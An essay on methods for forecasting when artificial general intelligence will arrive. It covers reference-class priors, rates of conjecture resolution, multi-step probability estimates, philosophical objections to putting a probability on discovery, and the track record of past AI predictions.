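To choose *N*, Davidson compared AGI with four reference classes. He thought the most relevant was technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, but he had picked them because they succeeded. To allow for this, he assumed that AGI had a 25% chance of arriving in its first 100 years, which gives 1/300. A more generous assumption, a 50% chance within 50 years, gives about 1/50.

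Davidson used two other classes to set upper limits. If only two developments in history have transformed work and society as much as AGI might, the chance of another in any one year should be below 1/130. If scientists in 2020 were trying to build ten transformative technologies, a method that predicted several of them would be built within a decade would be too optimistic, which suggested a limit of about 1/100. The fourth class, mathematical conjectures, gave about 1/170. Davidson settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. He called all these arguments fairly weak and thought others could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

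Davidson also tried treating each 1% increase in the total effort that researchers have ever put into AI as a trial, instead of each year. By his preferred measure, AI research had been growing by about 11% a year, while American research as a whole had grown by about 4%. Each year of AI research therefore contained more trials than a year in a typical field, and his central estimate for 2036 rose from 4% to 8%. He then counted each 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest system so far. This computing power had grown faster still, and his estimate rose to 15%.

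In 2021, Davidson averaged over these versions, with a 10% probability that AGI is impossible, and put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8%. He found anything from 1% to 18% plausible. His central figure for 2100 was 20%.

These figures are now out of date. Davidson deliberately ignored how close the systems of 2020 were to AGI, and warned that this made his near-term figures too high, because those systems were not nearly as capable as AGI. A forecaster who looks at the systems of 2026 may want to raise the figures instead.

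One of his results does not depend on recent evidence. Seventy years of failure lower a first-trial probability of 1/300 only to 1/370. Someone who thinks the chance for the next ten years is far below 2.6% can't justify that by citing researchers' failure since 1956. She must have other evidence or think that a well-informed person in 1956 should already have expected the work to take many centuries.

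Davidson's model still fits 1956 poorly. According to Epoch AI's guide to the report, he treats each calendar year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. But the first year had almost no chance, since computers had very little computing power and nobody knew where to begin. Davidson accepted that a constant chance is unrealistic, and checked his model against one in which researchers must complete several steps in order, so that the yearly chance starts very low, rises to a peak and slowly declines. After about 50 years the two models agreed to within a factor of about two.

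### Borrowing a rate from mathematics

People have to argue about what belongs in Davidson's other reference classes. Mathematical conjectures, for example, have a date when they were posed and, once someone settles them, a date when they were settled. Open problems in AI might resemble those in mathematics, so the time between these dates could suggest a rate at which AI problems are solved.

In 2014, the research project AI Impacts collected the conjectures it could find on Wikipedia, and in 2020 it checked which ones mathematicians had settled. Bergal reports in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* that the waits closely fit a constant hazard rate, meaning that an open conjecture has the same chance of being settled each year. Half of the conjectures were still open after 117 years, which implies a chance of about 0.6% a year. Davidson's figure of 1/170 comes from this rate.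 The same rate for machine intelligence would give about a 6% chance of success in the next ten years.

*On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) had also started from Wikipedia's list. Hisano and Sornette found dates for 144 conjectures, 60 of which mathematicians had resolved. A constant resolution rate of 1% a year fitted their data. That rate implies an average wait of 100 years, compared with about 170 under the AI Impacts rate. But several other curves fitted nearly as well, and Hisano and Sornette doubted that the data allowed any meaningful conclusion.

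They had good reasons. The number of recorded conjectures had grown by about 2% a year, roughly in step with the world's population, so most were too young to show how long a conjecture can stay open. Mathematicians also settle many conjectures within a few years, and these rarely become famous enough to be listed. Bergal adds that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone eventually proved it. Some of these biases make the typical wait look too long, others too short, and nobody knows the net effect.

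An article in *New Scientist* used 18 solved problems to estimate a 50% chance that someone would settle P versus NP, a famous question in computer science, by 2024. Readers objected that a list of solved problems leaves out the unsolved ones. In their response to the article, Hisano and Sornette offered 41% as their own best guess, despite their doubts. Nobody had settled the question by the end of 2024, but that is only weak evidence against a forecast of 41%.

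The 41% looks like a mistake for a different reason. At 1% a year, the chance of a proof in the 12 years from 2012 is only about 11%. Hisano and Sornette say they allowed for growth in the number of mathematicians, but growth of about 2% a year would raise this only to about 13%. A constant 1% a year would give 41% over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem. If that is how they got it, they included the 41 years from 1971 to 2012, in which they already knew nobody had succeeded. A forecast for machine intelligence that starts in 1956 and ignores the years of failure since then would make the same error.

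The rate at which conjectures are solved may also be changing. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported in August that AI models had begun solving open math problems, including several posed by Paul Erdős, and that many mathematicians saw this as a sudden shift in what the models can do. Waiting times from the past three centuries can't show how long a conjecture will stay open if machines are working on it too.

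### The eve of success

With a constant hazard rate, as with the 20-sided die, the expected wait never gets shorter. Let *W* be the average number of rolls until a 1 comes up. The player must roll once, and 95% of the time he fails and still has an average of *W* rolls ahead. So *W* = 1 + 0.95 × *W*, which gives *W* = 20. This holds however many rolls have already failed, because earlier rolls don't affect later ones.

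If 10,000 players have each failed 49 times, about 500 of them will succeed on the next roll. All 10,000 would be right to expect a wait of 20 rolls, including the 500 who are about to succeed.

The player knows how many sides his die has, but researchers don't know the equivalent for machine intelligence. This makes success look even less likely just before it happens. Suppose the die is equally likely to have 20 sides or 1,000. The chance of a 1 on the first roll is about 2.6%. Each failure makes the 1,000-sided die more likely, so the player should expect a longer wait. After 70 failures, he can be 97% sure that he has the 1,000-sided die, and the chance of a 1 on the next roll has fallen to about 0.24%.

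Forecasters who use the methods of Laplace or Davidson are in this position. Someone who had followed Laplace's rule since 1956 would have given a median wait of 21 years in 1976, 51 years in 2006 and 71 years in 2026. If machine intelligence arrived next year, she would have given her longest estimate just before it did. Her reasoning would have been sound, since failures are evidence that a task is hard. But we should expect this kind of rule to give a long estimate just before success as well as centuries before it.

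The opposite can happen when a task has several steps. If machine intelligence needs five insights in a row, nobody can finish in the first year, and the hazard rate rises as researchers find the earlier ones. A forecaster will see success getting closer if they can tell which steps are complete, but not if they learn each year only that the whole task is unfinished.

### Multiplying the steps

A forecaster who thinks she can name the remaining steps might estimate each one separately. Muehlhauser described people who list what AI still lacks, such as long-term memory or planning, and then guess the shortest time it could take to develop. He admitted that he did this himself and had not seen anyone rely on much more than gut feeling.

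In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this more explicitly. They listed ten things that they thought must all happen for transformative AGI to arrive by 2043, and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at a drug company, and Sanders worked at OpenAI. They were entering a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at roughly 10% to 45%.

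| What must happen by 2043 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| Someone finds a way for AGIs to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Companies make vastly more chips and electricity | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail the work | 70% |
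| AI itself does not cause a delay, for example by advising caution | 90% |
| War does not derail the work | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The arithmetic is valid as long as every step is necessary and every estimate assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conceded that anyone who multiplies ten probabilities is almost bound to get a small number. Ten steps at 90% come to 35%, and 20 come to 12%. Someone who is reluctant to go above 90% for anything can therefore make an event look unlikely just by dividing it into more steps.

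They named two errors that could make such a product too low. The first is overlooking a parallel path. If a step has a 16% chance of succeeding, but there is also an independent 30% chance that people find a way around it, the true figure is 41% and the final product should be more than twice as large. The second is estimating a step's chance as things stand today instead of assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded. If five steps each have a 50% chance but all depend on the same discovery, so that they succeed or fail together, the chance that all five succeed is 50%, but multiplying them as if they were independent gives 3%.

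Allyn-Feuer and Sanders denied making either error. They had kept the steps general, so most did not depend on a particular algorithm or design. Their one firm technical assumption, which they defended at length, was that AGI by 2043 would almost certainly run on transistors from expensive factories. They had also adjusted their estimates for a world on the way to AGI, often in ways that made AGI more likely. They expected much cheaper chips and much faster construction of factories and power stations in that world than they otherwise would have. But they also expected more war and regulation, because governments would see AGI coming.

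Critics can still ask whether Allyn-Feuer and Sanders adjusted enough. An AGI that could do research might help design cheaper chips, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that this would speed things up much, because chips are approaching physical limits on energy efficiency. If they were wrong, and the chance of running costs below $25 should be 60% and the chance of enough chips and electricity should be 80%, the product of all their probabilities would rise to only 2.6%. They invited readers to substitute their own numbers and predicted that few would get above 10%.

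The result is so low mainly because the target is so demanding. They were estimating the chance that AI will do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, on a scale that transforms the economy. A superhuman but expensive AGI would not count. Matching people across most intellectual work would not require the robots, the $25 limit or the huge increase in chip production. They put the chance that someone invents the algorithms by 2043 at 60%. They could therefore be right about their target even if machine intelligence arrives well before 2043.

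Needing many steps does not always lower the probability of an early date. Davidson also tried models in which AGI requires several independent achievements. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, he got a 4.2% probability of AGI by 2036 if it needs one achievement, 5.4% if it needs two, and 6.9% if it needs a hundred. In each case he kept the chance of success in the first 100 years the same. A task with many parts is very unlikely to succeed in its early years, so more of that chance falls in the later years, which are still to come. He also assumed nothing about how many parts researchers had already completed, whereas Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treated all ten of their steps as still ahead, with 20 years to complete them.

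## Is the timing of discovery beyond probability altogether?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 60% chance that someone will invent the algorithms for AGI by 2043. Some philosophers and economists object to giving any probability for such an event. They argue that discoveries can't be forecast because nobody can know in advance what people will learn.

### Popper's argument and the wheel

The philosopher Karl Popper made the best-known version of this objection in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). His target was historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which a scientist can work out its next stages. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post about the book, quotes the argument from Popper's preface. It has five steps:

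1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So no scientific theory of historical development can be a basis for predicting history.
5. So historicism is aiming at something impossible.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Popper thought this step convincing in itself, because if knowledge really grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 1957 had known what the internet would be and how it would work, that knowledge would already have existed in 1957.

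Popper admitted that this was not a proof. He had separately worked out a proof, which he published in 1982, that no scientist or calculating machine can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Roughly, to know today what answer you will reach next year, you would have to finish next year's work today, so you would have reached the answer today instead of predicting it.

In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the argument with a story. A man in the Old Stone Age predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. His companion asks what a wheel is, so he describes the rim, the spokes and the hub. He then realises that nobody will invent the wheel in the future, because he has just invented it. Ballor's *Tempering predictions of progress* quotes MacIntyre's conclusion that the notion of predicting a radically new concept is incoherent.

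### Predicting what and predicting when

The man could have predicted instead that within ten years someone would find a way for one person to move a load that now takes four. He would not have needed the concept of a wheel, and his companion could have checked the prediction ten years later. People can describe what a new idea would make possible, and give a probability that someone will have it by a certain date, even though Popper and MacIntyre showed that nobody can describe the idea itself before having it.

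Hilbert ranked three unsolved problems by how soon he expected them to be solved, without knowing how anyone would solve them. His ranking was wrong but coherent. Szilard knew what a chain reaction would do five years before anyone knew which element could sustain one.

Popper's stronger proof also doesn't rule out predicting when a result will come or giving probabilities to what it might be. An engineer can know that a computer will finish calculating the trillionth digit of pi by Friday without knowing what the digit is. Until then, she can reasonably give each of the ten digits a 10% chance.

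Muehlhauser made a related distinction in his 2016 study. He thought it was probably easier to make long-term forecasts of capabilities than of the technical solutions that provide them, because the economic incentives for a capability are stronger. For example, it is easier to predict how much computing a given sum will buy in 20 years than how the computer will be designed, because buyers want the computing and mostly don't care how the machine works.

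Suppose researchers are trying four independent routes to some capability, and each has a 30% chance of working by 2045. The chance that at least one works by then is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. If the routes are equally fast, a forecaster who must name the one that works first has only about a 19% chance of being right. She can therefore be fairly confident that the capability will arrive by 2045 while having little idea which route will produce it. But if all four routes depend on the same missing idea, the chance that any of them works falls towards 30%.

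Bill Gates once predicted that speech recognition, touch screens and tablets that read handwriting would change how people use computers. Ballor pointed out that MacIntyre's argument hardly applied to this prediction, since none of these was a radically new concept. People have likewise had the concept of machine intelligence since at least the 1950s and can describe it by pointing to what humans do, though they may lack the concepts needed to build it.

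MacIntyre did not think his argument made research wholly unpredictable. He held that people can rely on some regularities in social life, including that putting more qualified scientists to work on a well-defined problem makes an early solution more likely. That is a claim about the probability of a discovery by a given date.

Popper also limited his argument, saying that it refuted historical prediction only as far as the growth of knowledge may influence events. He allowed predictions that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. His argument still applies to machine intelligence, which depends heavily on new knowledge. Attaching conditions to a forecast can remove some of the other uncertainty. In a survey that Muehlhauser describes, Müller and Bostrom asked leading AI scientists to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That assumption set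 aside war and collapse, but the scientists still had to guess how fast people would make discoveries.

Popper's argument exposes a real difficulty for that guess. Geologists can estimate how much gold is still in the ground because they know how big the Earth is and how much of it they have explored. Nobody can survey the missing ideas like this, because knowing exactly how many remain might require knowing what they are. A forecaster who can't describe the remaining work must estimate indirectly how long it will take, from past cases or from trends in what machines can do.

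### When nobody can list the possibilities

Scientific American's *The Limits of Scientific Prediction* extends the objection to probabilities. Before tossing a coin, we know that it will land heads or tails. Without such a list of possible outcomes, called a sample space, there is nothing to assign probabilities to. Some early fish had lungs that happened to make them more buoyant, and in their descendants the lungs evolved into swim bladders, which control depth. A biologist studying the first of these fish could not have listed every use a lung might evolve to serve. The article argues that the same is true of inventions, since people keep finding unforeseen uses for old ones.

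For a date, however, the list of possibilities is easy to write. Machine intelligence either arrives by 2050 or it doesn't, and these two possibilities cover every route to it, including routes nobody has imagined. The objection is much stronger against a forecaster who adds up the chances of the routes she can think of. She will miss some routes, which may make her total too low, and some obstacles, which may make it too high.

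A complete list is not enough to assign probabilities, as the failure of the 50% rule showed. The forecaster also needs a reason to divide her probability one way rather than another.

Progress in AI also depends on companies, governments and thousands of researchers who react to one another, and some theorists hold that such social systems are unpredictable in principle. Lohse (2024), in *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, examined three arguments for this view and rejected all of them. He noted that social scientists hope at most to predict roughly how a system will develop, with a certain probability, not exactly what an organisation will do on a given day.

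One of Lohse's examples is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of neighbourhoods. Two kinds of people live on a grid, and each person moves if too many neighbours are of the other kind. Even when everyone is fairly tolerant, the grid separates into uniform areas. Nobody can deduce the final pattern directly from the rules, but a computer can predict it by running the steps faster than real people would take them.

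Forecasters can't use this method for a missing idea in AI. A simulation of researchers finding the idea would have to produce the idea itself, which is the situation Popper described. But forecasters can simulate or estimate the conditions for finding it, such as how many researchers will be looking and how much computing power they will have.

### What Knight and Keynes thought we cannot calculate

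Economists have argued about probabilities of this kind for a century. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), Frank Knight distinguished measurable *risk* from unmeasurable *uncertainty*. A champagne maker doesn't know which of his bottles will burst, but he knows from experience roughly how many will, and treats the loss as an ordinary cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory has no such record, because his situation is close to unique. Knight observed that the manufacturer still makes the best estimate he can, and also judges how likely it is to be right.

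The arrival of machine intelligence is uncertain in Knight's sense, meaning that there is no agreed set of similar cases from which to calculate its probability. Mathematicians have settled enough conjectures to estimate the rate at which conjectures are settled, much as a champagne maker can estimate the share of his bottles that will burst. But people disagree about whether building machine intelligence is like settling a conjecture, and counting more conjectures won't resolve that.

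John Maynard Keynes described the same problem in a 1937 article defending his *General Theory*. His examples of uncertainty were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest 20 years ahead, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the position of private owners of wealth in 1970. He wrote that "we simply do not know" about these things and that there was no scientific basis for calculating their probability. He did not count roulette as uncertain in this sense, and he considered even the weather only moderately uncertain.

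War broke out in Europe two and a half years later. That does not prove Keynes wrong, since he had not said that war was unlikely. He went on to say that practical people still have to act, and so must behave as if they had made a proper calculation. In his *Treatise on Probability* (1921), he had argued that some probabilities have no numerical value but can still be compared with others. For example, a person in 1937 who could not put a number on the chance of a European war could still see that it was at least as likely to come by 1970 as by 1940.

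### Do decisions reveal a probability?

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher who criticised Keynes's theory, proposed in 1926 to measure a person's belief by the odds at which she would act on it. He remarked that whenever we go to the station, we are betting that a train will run. Many Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief to be revised with evidence, have used this idea to argue that people who decline to give numbers already act on probabilities and would do better to state them.

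Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on preparations that will save $20 billion if machine intelligence arrives within ten years, and nothing otherwise. The spending pays for itself on average if the chance of arrival is above 5%. A minister who understands these figures and refuses to spend is acting as if the chance were below 5%, even if he says that nobody can know.

His refusal gives only an upper limit on the probability he assigns, and only if he accepts the figures for costs and savings and has no other reason to refuse. He might think that the preparations would fail, or that voters would blame him for the expense.

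The economist Daniel Ellsberg raised a deeper problem in 1961. In his example, an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on drawing a red ball than a black one for the same prize, but the same people would often rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If they were acting on a single probability for each colour, the first choice would imply that they think black has less than a one-third chance, and the second that they think it has more.

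So people's choices can fail to fit any single set of probabilities. A strict Bayesian would call this a mistake, but Ellsberg thought it might be reasonable to avoid bets with unknown odds. If he was right, a minister could treat the arrival of machine intelligence like a bet on the black balls, and his decisions would not reveal a single probability because he does not have one.

### A range of probabilities

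Someone in this state can still give a more exact answer than "I don't know". With *imprecise probabilities*, a forecaster uses every probability she thinks the evidence allows, instead of choosing one. If the evidence allows anything from 0 to 60 black balls out of 90, her probabilities of drawing a black ball range from 0 to two-thirds.

Suppose a forecaster can't justify any exact hazard rate for machine intelligence, but thinks a constant rate below 1% or above 5% a year would be unreasonable. The table shows what follows from these invented rates.

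| Hazard rate | Arrival within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 10% | 18% | 39% |
| 2% a year | 18% | 33% | 64% |
| 5% a year | 40% | 64% | 92% |

Her range for the next ten years is 10% to 40%. She has many distributions and will not choose among them, so this range is not an 80% interval.

The range is enough for some decisions. She would support the preparations that cost $1 billion and save $20 billion, because they are worthwhile at any probability above 5%. If they would save only $2 billion, she would reject them, because they would be worthwhile only at a probability above 50%. If they would save $5 billion, the threshold would be 20%, which is inside her range, so she would need another rule, such as preparing for the worst. People disagree about which rule is right.

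The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that using a range of probabilities instead of a single number leads to bad choices. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that machine intelligence arrives within 20 years at between 18% and 64%. Someone offers her a bet that pays $15 if it has not arrived by then and costs her $10 if it has. The bet is good if the chance of arrival is below 60%, but her range goes up to 64%, so she may refuse. Someone then offers her the opposite bet, which pays $15 if it arrives and costs $10 if it doesn't. That bet is good if the chance is above 40%, but her range goes down to 18%, so she may refuse again. Taking both bets would have won her $5 whatever happened.

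She could avoid the loss by considering the bets together, since the pair is worth $5 at every probability in her range. Elga replied that having already refused the first bet should not affect what she thinks of the second. His example shows that someone who uses a range has to plan ahead, while someone with a single probability does not. It doesn't help anyone find the right single probability, and if she chose 33% to escape the problem, she would have no better evidence for it than before.

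If she can't say why the hazard rate should be 2% instead of 3%, she may also be unable to say why her range should stop at 5% instead of 6%. She has replaced one arbitrary number with two, although a small error at the ends will change fewer of her decisions.

### Saying how easily the number would move

Bayesians can also report weak evidence by giving one number and saying how far new evidence would be likely to move it. Someone who has tossed a coin 10,000 times and found it fair gives heads a 50% chance, and someone who knows nothing about the coin may do the same. After three heads in a row, the first person will still say 50%, but the second, using Laplace's rule, will say 80%. Muehlhauser meant this kind of instability when he called his own interval unstable.

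A forecaster can also quantify how unstable her estimate is. She might give machine intelligence a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, and expect that a year of research results will move her to either 35% or 5%, with equal probability. These two figures must average 20%, because if she expected her probability to be higher on average next year, she should raise it now.

This information can change a decision. Suppose that preparations cost $1 billion and save $6 billion if machine intelligence arrives within the ten years. At her current probability of 20%, they are worth $200 million on average after their cost. If she waits a year, there is an even chance that her probability will rise to 35%, making the preparations worth $1.1 billion, and an even chance that it will fall and she will spend nothing. Waiting is therefore worth $550 million on average, which makes it the better choice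 unless the delay costs more than $350 million. If nothing she could learn would change her probability, she would gain nothing by waiting.

Her method requires her to choose the 35%, the 5% and the chance of each, and she may have no better grounds for these than for the 20%. But they imply a claim that other people can test within a year, unlike a 20% chance over ten years.

### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

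A person may reasonably use a weak probability for her own plans, but a government that restricts what people do needs reasons it can defend to them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They looked for three kinds of support for the probabilities that people give for AI destroying humanity: induction from similar past events, deduction from a well-tested theory, and the judgement of forecasters with a proven record. They found none of these good enough.

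That argument was about catastrophe, and only part of it applies to the date when machine intelligence arrives. No past event closely resembles human extinction by AI, but many inventions have taken decades of work. Those inventions are some evidence about timing, but the estimate depends so much on which ones a forecaster chooses that nobody can use them to defend an exact figure.

For asteroids, scientists can calculate a risk from what they know about orbits and collisions. The closest equivalent for machine intelligence has been to estimate how much computing the human brain does, and then work out when that much will be affordable. Muehlhauser placed very little weight on this method because estimates of the brain's computing differed by many orders of magnitude, and most AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the main difficulty. In 2015, AI Impacts estimated from one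 set of assumptions that an AI might compete with a person earning $100 an hour between 2027 and 2055. Another method implied that enough computing power to match a human brain was already available for about $3 an hour.

The arithmetic shows why the dates vary so much. If the price of computing halves every two years, an error by a factor of 1,000 in the estimate of the brain's computing power shifts the date by about 20 years, since 1,000 is roughly ten halvings. An error by a factor of a million shifts it by about 40. Even a perfect estimate would only show when the hardware would become affordable, and nobody has a theory of how long the software would take after that. Here Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies to dates almost unchanged.

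Their argument about forecasters applies less well to machine intelligence. Suppose that one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, and another gives each 0.1%. If none happens, we can hardly tell from the record which forecaster is more accurate, because even if the first is right, there was a 37% chance that none would happen. But machine intelligence comes at the end of a long series of lesser achievements, and people can make and score forecasts of those. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves thought that forecasting such milestones was more achievable. A good record on milestones is evidence of skill, but people who are good at predicting next year's test scores may be no good at predicting the next 30 years.

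The estimates people give may also not depend much on the reasons they state. Muehlhauser sometimes seemed to change people's minds about part of their case, such as what to learn from failed forecasts, but this rarely changed their overall estimate. He suspected that the parts they discussed had never determined the estimate, and that the same might be true of his own. If removing a reason doesn't change a forecast, that reason doesn't support it.

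Narayanan and Kapoor have since paid more attention to what happens after a capability exists. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that AI will transform the economy over decades, because people and organisations are slow to adopt new technology. They recommended policies that make society more resilient under many outcomes. In *AGI is not a milestone*, also from 2025, they denied that crossing any capability threshold would bring sudden effects.

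If they are right, the date of arrival matters less to governments, and so does the lack of a good probability for it. But "over decades" is also a forecast. Anyone who relies on it must think a transformation within five years is unlikely, even if they give no percentage. The reasoning about adoption behind this forecast is easier to examine than a bare number, and a reader who thinks companies can change faster will know why she expects an earlier date.

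### Which numbers are worse than others?

The objections show that no precise number is justified, but not that all numbers are equally good. Nobody has evidence that could settle whether machine intelligence has a 20% or a 25% chance of arriving within ten years, and a figure like 22.4% is the output of a formula whose inputs are guesses.

Some forecasts are inconsistent. A person who gives a 30% chance of arrival by 2040 and a 20% chance by 2050 has made a mistake that anyone can find without knowing anything about AI. Other forecasts, such as a 99% chance of arrival in the single year 2071, would require knowledge that nobody has.

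Someone who really thought that all numbers were equally good could also never learn anything about the date. Suppose that a new result is three times as likely if machine intelligence is less than ten years away as it is otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the forecaster whose range was 10% to 40% now has a range of 25% to 67%. But a forecaster whose range includes every probability between 0 and 100% still has the same range afterward. The result raises her 10% to 25%, but it also raises her 3.6% to 10%, and in the same way a lower probability takes the place of every other one that rises. She could watch machines take over one profession after another and still have no opinion about the next ten years. Most people who say "nobody knows" would change their minds after seeing enough evidence, which means that they already think some probabilities are too high or too low.

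People who decline to give numbers still have a good practical reason, because listeners tend to remember the number and forget the warning. A careful author of a scientific paper claims only what the evidence would force a doubter to accept, and by that standard giving no date is correct. An insurer who has to quote a price, or a minister who has to set a budget, needs the best available guess even when the evidence is poor. Aaronson followed something like the first standard in 2009, when he would give a number only as a game, while Yudkowsky followed the second. They could have agreed on everything either of them knew about AI and still answered differently when asked for a date.

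## How well have dated forecasts about AI done?

Researchers have been giving dates for machine intelligence since the 1950s, and enough of those dates have passed for us to check the forecasts. The best-known forecasts are among the earliest, and most of them gave dates that were much too soon.

In a 1957 speech written with his colleague Allen Newell, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon announced that there were now "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that in a "visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind does. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) points out that both men were extremely well-informed and expected extreme changes within about ten years. Simon set no date for the general claim, but he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took 40.

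In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original sources of many early predictions and concluded that people often exaggerate how wild those predictions were. His main example is Simon's claim that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser dates the claim to 1960, rather than the commonly cited 1965, so the twenty years ended in 1980. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment, solving some kinds of unfamiliar problem and serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting anything like human-level AI.

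This defence only partly works. Comparative advantage determines who does which job even when one party is better at all of them. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still leaves the typing to him, because her time is worth more in the operating theatre. So Simon could have meant exactly what he wrote about the machines' abilities and still expected people to have jobs, but his forecast of what machines could do by 1980 was wrong.

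Critics often quote Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as saying in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away. The quotation comes from an article by Brad Darrach in *Life* magazine. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Darrach was careless. He misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the robot could explore the Moon alone for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Another researcher he interviewed said many of Darrach's quotations were imaginary or out of context.

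Minsky later said that he had really agreed with John McCarthy, who thought an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. The earliest evidence Muehlhauser could find that Minsky held this view is from 1981. In 1967 Minsky had written that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Nobody disputes that he wrote this, so critics would do better to quote it instead.

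I. J. Good kept revising his forecast. His guess in 1959 implied a date of about 1979. In 1962 he named 1978, and in 1970 he named 1994, give or take ten years. He described the target differently each time, but the date was always 16 to 24 years away.

### The survey that said "more than 50 years"

Not everyone in the field was so hopeful. In 1973 the AI researcher Donald Michie published a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. They estimated how many years it would take to build a computing system with adult human intelligence. By Muehlhauser's reading, 27% expected this within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years.

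Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, calculated that the median answer in Michie's poll was 50 years, longer than in almost all later surveys, whose medians were usually 30 to 40 years. Respondents seem to have had only five answers to choose from, so some who expected a wait of 35 years may have chosen 50. Even so, she concluded that researchers had not simply said "twenty years" every year since Dartmouth. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, Michie wrote little about the method, and it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself.

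The 50 years ended in 2022. Muehlhauser had already suggested in a 2013 post for MIRI that the experts in this poll did pretty well, since "more than 50 years" was the most common answer and looked likely to be correct. But 59% of them had chosen an earlier date. Those who chose correctly may still have disagreed completely about when machine intelligence would arrive, because their answer had no upper limit and covered both 2030 and the year 4000.

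Their answer would still have been useful in 1972 to anyone deciding whether to prepare for machine intelligence by 1990. How impressive the poll looks also depends on the definition of machine intelligence. Chen and colleagues count today's language models as generally intelligent, so they could say that the people who chose 50 years were nearly right.

### Ninety-five dates and a misread column

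In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to use a proper record of predictions instead of famous examples. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) had searched the literature from 1950 onward and collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. If a forecaster had named a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. If the forecaster had given a range, he used the middle. That rule would turn McCarthy's "five to 500 years" into a forecast of 252 years, which is not what McCarthy meant. Armstrong also had to decide whether phrases like "within thirty years" meant a range or a deadline.

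People often predicted that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years. Armstrong and Sotala found this in 21 of the 62 forecasts they attributed to experts and 13 of the 33 they attributed to non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. The predicted dates often differed by 50 years. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise did not improve forecasts of when AI would arrive.

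They also tested whether forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 forecasts they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so they rejected the idea.

The finding about experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column showing whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how people reached their predictions, and treated the entries marked "expert authority" as the experts. An AI researcher who gave reasons for a forecast could therefore count as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and I. J. Good each appeared in both groups.

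Sotala (2016) blamed the error on a miscommunication about what the data meant, and noted that Grace could find it only because he and Armstrong had published their data. MIRI added a warning to the paper in 2017. By then the claim had spread, and Armstrong and Sotala had repeated it in a second paper in 2014.

Armstrong then sorted the forecasts again, this time by what the forecasters did for a living. Grace published his results.

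| Forecasters | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look quite different, though Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. The difference doesn't show that any group forecasts better. People who think general AI is near are more likely to choose to work on it, so their belief in early dates may have led to their expertise rather than resulted from it.

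According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, Grace's research project also cleaned up the data. It removed duplicates, survey results that the dataset had counted as one person's prediction, repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years, and predictions that weren't about general AI. It also added some missing predictions, bringing the final total to 65. The median date stayed at 2030. Forecasts made before and after 2000 gave similar waits, but the six earliest, all from before 1980, each gave a wait shorter than the median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only once in 64 times.

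People who volunteer a prediction may also differ from people who only answer when asked, because someone with an exciting forecast has more reason to publish it. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar groups and found that the dates in the surveys were roughly a decade later.

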